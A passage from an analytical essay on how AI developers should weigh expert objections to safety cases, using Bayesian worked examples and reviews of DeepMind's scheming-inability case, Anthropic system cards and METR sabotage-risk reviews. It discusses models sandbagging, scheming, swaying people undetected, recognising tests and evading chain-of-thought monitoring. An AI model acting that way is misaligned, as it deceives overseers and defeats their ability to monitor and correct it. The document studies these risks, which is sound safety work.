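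The 86% also answers Elga's question about how likely the company would have been to be right if this critic disagreed. This suggests writing down the two probabilities before reading the critique, because someone who has already read it and disliked it can easily choose numbers that justify dismissing it.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives a standard example from medicine. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. When psychologists ask how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, the average answer is 85%. The right answer is about 9%, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that most positive results are false alarms.

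Suppose experts are three times as likely to raise an objection if the safety case is wrong as if it is right. That objection should lower a developer's confidence in its safety case from 95% to 86%, or from 60% to 33%. A developer that started at 99.9% would only drop to 99.7%. If a developer's confidence barely moves whatever critics say, it may have had too little reason to start so high.

### Two critics who read the same document

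A second researcher, whom the company regards equally highly, now objects as well. If the two objections were independent apart from both depending on whether the claim is true, the company could multiply the two ratios, 3 × 3 = 9, which would leave it 68% confident. But both critics read the same document and noticed the same small sample, and the second may have read the first one's post.

So the company should ask how likely the second critic was to object *given that the first already had*. Suppose the answer is 0.7 if the claim is false and 0.6 if it is true:

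| | If the claim is false | If the claim is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic objects | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Second objects, given that the first did | 0.7 | 0.6 | about 1.17 |
| Both object | 0.42 | 0.12 | 3.5 |

A joint ratio of 3.5 leaves the company 84% confident. The second critic has lowered its confidence by about two percentage points, rather than the eighteen that would have resulted from multiplying the two critics' ratios.

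Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of someone who is only 40% likely to agree with the guru, if that person is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

A second opinion is valuable to the extent that the second person would have noticed if the first had made a mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, or may have looked hard for flaws in the first person's reasons and found none. The company can ask the second critic what he did, and if he tested M himself, it should treat his objection as much closer to independent.

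The same discount applies to supporters. Three favourable reviewers who all worked from one briefing by the developer are worth little more than one.

### When the objection undercuts the evidence

So far the company has treated an objection as testimony that a claim is false. An undercutting objection instead requires the company to revise the weight it gave to its own evidence.

Suppose the company thought, before testing M, that sub-claim 2 was as likely to be true as false. It assumed that an M capable of breaking in would fail all fifty attempts only one time in nineteen, while an incapable M would certainly fail them all. The fifty failures therefore favoured the claim by 19 to 1 and raised the company's confidence to 95%. The researcher then pointed out that the copied network had no employees. If M's best method is to trick people, even a capable M might fail all fifty attempts one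 time in three. On that estimate, the failures favour the claim by only 3 to 1, and the company should be 75% confident.

This objection lowers the company's confidence by twenty points, although the researcher has given it no reason to think M is dangerous. The size of the drop doesn't depend on who she is, provided the company agrees with her about the test. If she had shown that the test was worthless, for example because the records server was switched off, the company's confidence would return to its starting point of 50%. An undercutting objection cannot by itself lower confidence below that point, but a rebutting objection can.

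The drop in confidence depends on how much other evidence supports the claim. If separate evidence had made the company 80% confident before the test, the same correction would lower its post-test confidence from about 99% to 92%.

Once the company has made this correction, it should not also divide its odds by 3 because a respected researcher objected. The 3 was an estimate of how much her objection should lower the odds before the company knew her reasons. The company should lower its odds further only for a reason the correction left out, such as that she still believes the test is even weaker than the company now thinks.

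### Which critics deserve more weight

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. He suspects that track records may be the best evidence.

A developer should judge an expert's knowledge separately for each objection. Somebody who knows how criminals get into hospitals may know very little about getting the best performance out of a language model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* was written by people with backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had not worked on safety cases before. Their opinion on whether DeepMind's argument meets the standards of safety engineering deserves considerable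 weight, but their opinion on how well Google's internal controls work deserves less, because they had no inside view of those controls.

Non-experts can sometimes check an expert's record. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Hardly anybody can verify it now, but everybody there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Some objections to safety cases become checkable in the same way. If the researcher says that M would succeed given 500 attempts, the company can run them. A developer that keeps a register of objections can count how often each critic turned out to be right. It should count only disputes that a new test or a real incident has settled, since otherwise it would be deciding for itself who was right.

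On conflicts of interest, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be bias, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Still, approval from a sponsored reviewer should count for less than approval from an independent one. It is fair to ask whether this applies to METR, which depends on developers for access. But an objection from a reviewer who has something to lose by objecting deserves more weight than usual, because that reviewer would be unlikely to object without good cause.

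A critic who stands to gain attention, funding or clients is more likely to object even when the claim is true, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Goldman also warns that a whole field may exaggerate the strength of its findings when it competes for money. Outsiders would find this bias hard to detect, because the other experts they would naturally consult share it. People who study the dangers of AI and people who build it could equally have this bias.

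Some philosophers would give expert testimony very little weight. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. Anyone who accepts this should use a ratio close to 1 for a bare expert opinion. This view would not help the developer much, because many safety cases rely on the judgement of the developer's own experts, and the same doubt applies to them.

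### Selection and silence

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce figures showing that the planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines rather than the fuselage, which had looked like the place for it, because planes hit badly in the engines had not come back to be counted.

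Published criticism has a similar gap. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a safety case may write a paper about it, but one who finds none usually moves on to something else, and the developer never hears about that review.

Suppose ten experts have read the case independently, and each, as before, has a 0.6 probability of objecting if the claim is false and 0.2 if it is true. Even if the claim is true, there is an 89% chance that at least one will object. So the company learns almost nothing from hearing that somebody has objected unless it also knows roughly how many experts read the case.

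The value of silence depends on the same information:

| What the company learns | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten readers objected | 1.12 | 94% |
| One expert who certainly read the case did not object | 0.5 | 97% |
| One expert who had a one-in-ten chance of having read it did not object | 0.96 | 95% |

A developer that says "no expert has challenged this claim" is usually in the position described by the last row. Experts may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a confidentiality agreement or worry about losing access. The reviewers of DeepMind's case mention the worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. They published their criticism anyway, and say they took care to be constructive, but others with the same worry might have kept quiet.

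Explicit agreement is better evidence than silence, provided the expert has examined the claim. It is strongest when the expert was trying to prove the claim wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. Suppose such a reviewer would object with probability 0.9 if a claim is false and 0.6 if it is true. An objection is then only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. But a reviewer who tries hard is only a quarter as likely to report finding nothing wrong if the claim is false, so that report would raise the company's confidence in the claim from 95% to almost 99%. A developer that wants agreement to be strong evidence should therefore pick reviewers who would be glad to find a flaw.

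### Confirmation measures in safety cases

Safety engineers have a more formal way of judging how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that someone can be very confident in a claim after seeing the evidence merely because they were already confident before. To find out what the evidence contributed, they use confirmation measures, which philosophers and statisticians developed over the last century. Some of these compare confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Others compare the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

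Here are four of them applied to the test of M, starting from even odds. C is the claim, E is the fifty failures, and logarithms are base 10.

| Measure | What it calculates | If the test is worth 19 to 1 | If it is worth 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | log of P(C given E) ÷ P(C) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Good | log of P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not-C) | 1.28 | 0.48 |
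| Kemeny and Oppenheim | The difference between P(E given C) and P(E given not-C), divided by their sum | 0.90 | 0.50 |

I. J. Good's measure is the logarithm of the inverted likelihood ratio, so evidence that supports the claim gets a positive score. The measures can rank pieces of evidence differently, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree when the evidence is as strong as a safety case needs. They see a benefit in using more than one because the assessor has to consider a different question for each. Good's measure is particularly useful against confirmation bias because calculating it requires the assessor to consider how likely the same test results would be if the claim were false.

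They also use these measures to explain why varied evidence is worth more. After M has failed fifty times, nobody would be surprised if it failed another fifty on the same network, so a second batch adds little. The most useful new evidence would be surprising given only the first test's results, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. For M, that might mean a test with simulated employees. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), by the same two authors, proposes a way to calculate confidence in a whole argument that accounts for how much its sub-claims depend on one another.

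Bloomfield and Rushby prefer numbers but do not require them, asking only that the written justification cover how far the evidence supports the claim or distinguishes it from the alternatives. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopted their approach for a case about AI and cyberattacks, in the hope that it would allow useful comparisons even if it could not produce an absolute probability for the top-level claim. According to the paper, the approach is not widely used, and no more than two of the 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way of gaining confidence.

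The reviewers of DeepMind's case also tried to estimate confidence numerically, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives three reasons for leaving point estimates out of the main text. The required probabilities were highly subjective. The pieces of evidence overlapped, so they were not independent. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, which more precise arithmetic would not settle.

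Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Counting them as nine separate pieces of evidence would be the same mistake as multiplying the likelihood ratios of two critics who had read the same document.

The reviewers instead used five categories: strong, moderate and weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They judged the tests to be moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the kind of stealth that would matter in deployment. The two members who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said the outputs were not directly useful. This admission is notable because Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop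 the method, co-wrote the paper.

I think they were right not to publish a number, because readers would have remembered it and forgotten how much guesswork went into it. The guesswork matters less for a developer working privately, which can try a range of values and see whether the answer changes. If the company behind M thinks the ratio for an objection could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, its confidence should end up between 93% and 76%. If it would make the same decision at both ends, it doesn't need to argue about the exact ratio. Otherwise, it should look for evidence that would narrow the range before it decides.

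## Objections made from public documents alone

The security researcher who wrote to the company behind M had read only its safety case. The company's easiest reply is that she has not seen its data, and sometimes that is a good answer. To find out whether it is, the company can check whether anything in its records could resolve her objection without any change to the published text.

She complains that fifty attempts are too few. If the company has run another 5,000 attempts without publishing them, those attempts are a good reason to believe the claim, but a safety case that cites fifty is still weak, and the company ought to rewrite it. She may also doubt that M had enough time on each attempt. If the company's logs show that M had three days every time, her doubt is resolved and the argument can stay as it was.

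In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what exactly a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. An outsider who has only the public document can usually work out what the claim is and whether the test described fits it, but has to rely on the developer's account of how the test went.

| Objection | Can an outsider establish it? | When "you have not seen our data" is an answer |
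|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. | Yes | Never. Unpublished data may support the conclusion in another way, but that is a new argument, which the developer has yet to publish. |
| A key term has no definition. | Yes | Never |
| The argument relies on a premise that the developer left out. | Yes, but often not whether the premise is true | When the critic says the premise is false. It doesn't excuse leaving it out. |
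| The developer miscounted its results. | Yes, if the results are in the document | Only if the published figures are themselves wrong, and then the developer owes a correction |
| A counter-example refutes a general claim. | Yes | When the data show that it couldn't happen with this system. The claim should then mention whatever prevents it. |
| The developer may have run a test badly. | Rarely | Yes, if the developer also explains what the data show |
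| A safeguard may not exist, or may not work. | Only if using the product reveals it | Yes, on the same condition |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contained one error that any careful reader could have caught and another that only someone with the records could have known about. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the first, which was in the summary. It had called the alignment risk "low", while a later section called it "very low". Anthropic also corrected its account of a test called BenchCAD, which had described a change to the grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test.

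When an objection depends on data that critics lack, they should put it as a question or limit it to what the developer reported. For example, a critic can write "The company doesn't say how long M had" instead of "M had too little time," which would be a guess.

### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

The fullest criticism of this sort so far is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026. The work took about four person-months. The argument under review has a simple form:

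1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind's logic is sound, because if harm requires two abilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both because they dispute the first premise. They think a model with only one of the abilities could still do severe harm. For instance, a model that is poor at working out its own situation might not have to if its users have already described that situation in their instructions.

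The reviewers also found that the conclusion was broader than the argument. DeepMind claims in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its abstract calls the model only "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text concerns only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would stop other kinds of harm. If so, the broad claim depends heavily on that oversight.

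The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents, which the reviewers cited against DeepMind's claim about ordinary oversight, are also public knowledge. DeepMind could use internal data to argue that Google's controls would have caught the kind of software changes that caused them. But then its claim would be about Google's controls, and it would have to describe them.

DeepMind could also narrow the claim to deliberate harm. That would rule out both accidents as direct counter-examples, but not the reviewers' third example, in which a trader's hidden positions cost the French bank Société Générale about €4.9 billion in 2008. DeepMind might reply that the trader was unusually good at hiding things, and the argument would then be about how good at hiding things someone must be to cause such harm.

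Outside experts can also check citations without internal data. DeepMind labelled the need for situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two works for it. The reviewers found that one of these also discusses alignment failures that need no situational awareness. They think the two works show that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that the danger begins at the "basic" level.

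For the second premise, the reviewers' split verdict on the stealth tests also applied to the tests of situational awareness:

| Ability | Narrow claim, moderately supported | Broad claim, weakly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably notice and remove the particular obstacles in these tests. | They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. |

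The broad claims are less well supported because the models may have failed the tests for other reasons. A model might fail a test of situational awareness because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss anything a model learns about its circumstances over many sessions. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim.

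Finally, they built three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion. It is not an argument that harm will happen.

The first objection concerns DeepMind's use of tests. A model might do badly on purpose (sandbagging), a limitation DeepMind itself listed. The reviewers also argue that testing a model's behaviour from outside can never provide enough assurance where severe harm is possible, because safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion in such cases. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. By the same arithmetic, M's fifty failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 6%.

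The second objection concerns human oversight. DeepMind never specified who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who can shut it down. The reviewers doubt that oversight designed for employees would work as well on a system that is faster than they are and produces far more than anyone can read. They cite DeepMind's results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

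The third objection is that DeepMind assessed the product but not the organisation around it. Test results for one version of a model don't automatically apply to the next, and they mean little if the testing software is faulty. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure.

If DeepMind answered the first counter-case by saying that the reviewers had not seen its data, the reply would be weak, because DeepMind had published the tests and its argument from them. The same reply to the third counter-case would be much stronger. Google may well have strict rules for changing software and a clear chain of command for safety decisions, and a research paper would be an odd place to describe them. The reviewers mostly allow for this, saying that if the engineering documents they expected exist, they did not have access to them. But in the third counter-case they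 also state as fact that DeepMind employs no measures against sandbagging, when they could know only that DeepMind reported none.

#### What the reviewers had to supply

The reviewers had to supply much that DeepMind left out. They wrote their own definition of severe harm and their own list of ways it could come about. They modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model itself. They also rated the system's criticality as high, based on the severity of the possible harm, how many people it could reach and how easily anyone could control it.

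A developer can challenge each of these additions. If "internal deployment" meant a few dozen researchers using Gemini without access to Google's products, the reviewers' estimate of how far harm could spread would be much too high, but they would still be right that DeepMind never defined the term.

The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost at once, and asked for the missing documents before going further. Many of the problems the final paper describes were already in the team's pooled notes from a first reading of the case. A developer that can't wait three months for a full review could therefore learn a good deal by asking several qualified people to spend a few days each on the case.

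The reviewers gave DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft. They report no comments in their paper, and DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply. That doesn't mean DeepMind agrees with them. It may regard the case as research it has since moved past. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and weaknesses.

### From missing explanations to hidden safeguards

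Outsiders were making simpler objections of this kind a year earlier. In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published from their tests for dangerous capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies do about safety, mainly objected that the companies rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe, or what results would have changed their minds.

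OpenAI's o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was still below the company's danger level. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. Internal data would not have answered these objections, because the critic wanted the companies to explain their reasoning.

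He also thought that the companies were getting too little out of their models and so underestimating them. His case for this was weaker. He admitted that public information made a systematic analysis impossible and that he had cherry-picked his examples. Some examples were still striking, because somebody had redone the tests. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%, which shows that outsiders with access to a model don't always need the developer's data. He added that Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. When DeepMind rescored its one test of AI research ability to allow for several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

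By that August, the companies had changed their position. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now relied on filters to block harmful answers and on security to stop anyone stealing the models.

This resolved his main complaint about those models, because the companies had dropped the claim he was criticizing. It also made criticism harder, because outsiders can check whether a conclusion follows from published test scores, but not whether a filter is always on or whether a company's security would keep out a criminal gang.

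Stein-Perlman had to judge developers' security claims by their plausibility. He believed DeepMind's claim about its security, although DeepMind offered no evidence, because the claim was modest. He didn't believe xAI's claim that it could stop any motivated non-state attacker, partly because even Google doesn't claim that much. These are sensible guesses, and a developer with good evidence could fairly ask him to change his mind.

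Outside experts now have more information to work from. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two of METR's own risk assessment exercises from 2026 alongside its reviews of developers' assessments, some of which used internal data. In at least some cases, developers also explain themselves better than they did in 2025.

### The chemical and biological verdict on Mythos 5.1

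One such case is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very rare experts a well-funded team would need to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It published the scales experts had used to rate the model and listed the weaknesses it considered disqualifying, such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. Stein-Perlman had asked for this sort of explanation.

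Outside researchers who reviewed this verdict in September 2026 agreed with it on the public evidence but were less satisfied with the support given for it.

The critics first objected that the verdict depended on very few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three rated the model on chemistry. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic emphasized that nobody gave it a 4, the score for help on a par with a world-leading expert. But if one in five qualified experts would have given a 4, a group of three would include none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The system card gives the number of chemistry ratings, so Anthropic could answer this part of the objection from its records only if it had left some ratings out of the card.

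The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had given the model too few resources. The task was to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Pricing the tokens at $50 and human time at $150 to $250 an hour, the reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Those prices alone would give a ratio of six to fifteen. Cost is a crude measure, since a model may do in a minute what takes a person an hour. The reviewers acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without more information, and asked Anthropic for scores at larger budgets.

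Anthropic had already published something close to that, a second version of the test in which models had 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the models also got eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts, so the system card doesn't show how much the extra budget helped. Anthropic could find out by running the test with the larger budget and no reports.

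The answer would make little difference to the verdict, though. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the best performers in the US job market at this task even on the smaller budget. It still concluded that the model fell short, because people who worked with the model found weaknesses that a higher score on the RNA test would not remove.

A critic could challenge the human tests more strongly using only what Anthropic published. Anthropic says that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help out of a model. If so, a low rating may partly reflect the expert's limited skill with the model. The participants also generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat weaker in the relevant ways, which it says modestly reduces its confidence.

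Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', so the model looks uncomfortably close to replacing scarce experts. Anthropic replies that the specialists still did modestly better because they spotted technical details the model missed, and five teams working on one crop disease are too few to settle the question. But a critic can still ask, from the public documents alone, why Anthropic gave this result so little weight.

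The reviewers' last complaint was that no independent body had assessed the chemical and biological risks. In their summary, they say that Anthropic did not ask third parties for an assessment, but later they say only that Anthropic had not disclosed one. An outsider can know only the second claim from public documents. If an assessment took place, Anthropic could refute the first claim by naming the assessor, but it would still have to explain why it had not disclosed the assessment.

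### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Outsiders who can't see the data may also be unable to repeat the tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reported that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the card's strongest results for these models, which came before Mythos 5.1. Those results depended on Anthropic's own testing software, private evaluation methods, very large amounts of computing or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors'.

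Independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the models either. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filters either refused certain questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and at 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions for 30 days. Nobody could independently test Mythos 5 because it wasn't available to the public.

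Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most developers' own scores were close to its results. This is some reassurance that the published scores are not inflated. It is less reassuring about internal tests, which outsiders cannot rerun, because developers reporting a GPQA score know that anybody can check it.

The direction of a possible error also matters for a safety case. Outsiders usually most want to reproduce impressive results. If a developer exaggerated those, its model would be less capable than advertised, which is bad for customers but doesn't weaken a claim that the model lacks some dangerous ability. Low scores that nobody can reproduce are more worrying, because a badly run test can give a capable model a low score. A developer that relies on a low score should give outsiders a way to check it, or have somebody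 independent repeat the test.

Simula also made a complaint that didn't depend on reproducing any results. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some areas of safety, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, and Simula thought Anthropic had reported this without emphasis under a reassuring headline. Anthropic can't answer this complaint with more data. Readers can judge it by comparing the headline with the results.

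### Who has to prove what

A developer that claims its model is safe enough should have to support the claim, because it chose to release the model, benefits from doing so and holds most of the evidence. Critics have to support their objections by identifying the faulty step and explaining the fault, but they don't have to show that the model is dangerous. The security researcher can point out that fifty attempts are too few without knowing whether M could break into a hospital. If she claims that M can break into a hospital, she has to support that claim too, and the developer can then reasonably reply that she has not seen its data.

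This arrangement could become unfair to developers, because a critic can always ask for one more document. The reviewers of DeepMind's case list many things developers ought to provide, including a log of hazards, numerical targets for reducing risk and a plan linking every safety requirement to a test. They took these expectations from industries such as aviation, and judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

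A developer may reasonably ask which standard a critic is using and why it fits. Much of that list would be excessive for a research paper, but it is much more reasonable for a model that thousands of Google engineers use. But if no AI developer can meet the appropriate standard, that doesn't make the claim true. The developer should claim less, or admit how much doubt remains and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

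#### What silence shows

Critics often treat missing information as a bad sign. How bad a sign it is depends on how likely the developer would have been to publish good news.

Suppose a reader is 95% confident that M cannot carry out a break-in, then notices that the company reports no test with simulated employees. Assume such a test would give the right answer, and that the company would publish a good result with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The table shows how the company's silence should change the reader's confidence.

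| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the test. | 4.5 | 81% |
| There is an even chance that it never ran the test. | 1.6 | 92% |
| It ran the test, but details would help criminals, so it would publish even a good result with probability only 0.2. | 1.1 | 94% |

Silence is most suspicious when the developer certainly has the information and would lose little by sharing it. In August 2025, British lawmakers complained in a letter that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also objected that the model card had no substantive detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments.

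Naming a tester seems unlikely to help anyone misuse a model, so the usual excuse for secrecy is weak here. An agency might have asked for confidentiality, but DeepMind could have said so. By contrast, careful and careless developers alike would withhold the design of a monitoring system, so a critic can infer very little from a developer's refusal to publish it.

Checklists make it easier to interpret omissions in a developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a list of the details that third parties need in order to review a chemical or biological test. If a developer has agreed to follow such a list and leaves an item blank, readers can at least ask why.

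#### Declaring what is withheld

The reviewers of DeepMind's case accept that developers must keep some evidence private. They ask developers to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. This is a modest request, and meeting it would spare critics much of the guessing about whether unpublished evidence exists.

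Anthropic does some of this in the Mythos 5.1 system card. One of its two tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has dramatically sped up the field's progress. Anthropic says that its finding of no such speed-up rests partly on internal measures, and that it removed many of them from the public version of its August Risk Report because they are sensitive. Readers can't check the measures, but they know which conclusion would be in doubt if the measures turned out to be poor.

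The company behind M could do the same in a few sentences. It might write that it ran a further test with simulated employees, that the test supports sub-claim 2, that M failed every attempt, and that it is withholding the scripts because criminals could use them. It should also say when it ran the test, since results gathered after the release could not have justified it. If sub-claim 2 depends on this test, the company should say so, because the public case then doesn't establish the claim and readers must trust the company for the rest.

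## What changes when reviewers see internal data

A company that withholds evidence from the public can still show it to a reviewer. Suppose the company behind M lets the security researcher read its test logs under a confidentiality agreement. She learns that M had three days for every attempt, so she no longer doubts that it had enough time. She also learns that M once reached the patient records and that a tester attributed it to a glitch, which gives her a more serious objection than the one she dropped.

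METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with roughly this kind of access since 2025. It has published which of its objections Anthropic answered, which it could not have found without that access, and how much control Anthropic kept over the text.

### Objections that an answer can settle

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), lists nine minor and three significant issues. During the review, METR questioned Anthropic in writing and in calls, and Anthropic rewrote parts of its report.

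Readers can follow individual objections in the review of Anthropic's next sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, marks the issues that reviewers dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic had told them privately.

| METR's first objection | What Anthropic said privately | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The report gave too little information about whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. | It shared the results of its scan of the tasks, of further scans and of a human review. The scan had failed on 4% of tasks, and staff had given those a basic check. | Downgraded from significant to minor |
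| Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and the report did not explain why. | It explained something about the cause. | Minor issue dropped |
| Anthropic could have checked whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat on a task. | The model generally does. | Minor issue dropped |
| Anthropic said it had not got the best out of the model on a test of rare, deliberate failures, but did not give the score. | The score was low. | Minor issue settled, then removed altogether once Anthropic added information to its report |

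Anthropic seems to have had most of these answers already. METR needed somebody to tell it a fact, and a short message was enough.

The six significant issues remaining in the March review all concern Anthropic's reasoning. METR had no significant complaint left about the adequacy of the information for any claim. One issue is that Opus 4.6 can probably recognise when a test scenario is artificial, so its good behaviour there means little until Anthropic finds out how often this happens and how it changes the model's behaviour. Another is that Anthropic had not used training as forceful as the model's real training to measure directly how well the model can reason without writing its reasoning down. METR had particular reason to ask about this because its own preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning switched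 off.

Those two objections call for experiments, so Anthropic could not have settled them with a message. Once a developer has answered every factual question from a reviewer with access to internal data, it should expect most of the remaining objections to call for experiments too. It also can't reply that the reviewer hasn't seen the data.

When a developer settles an objection in private, the published safety case stays the same. METR notes that the risk report doesn't include Anthropic's explanation of why there were fewer refusals. Anthropic handled the low test score better by adding the information to the revised report, where everyone could use it.

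### Objections that only access can produce

Early in the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and monitoring would then miss more of them.

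Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of the report. It later described the matter publicly in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The corrected answer strengthened one of the three significant issues in the final review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive without reasoning about it in writing. METR replied that the model might do so naturally or might have learned to in training, especially if training had penalized such reasoning. A critic with only the public documents could have raised this possibility, but could not have known that Anthropic's first answer was wrong, and METR would not have known either if it had accepted the checklist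 as returned.

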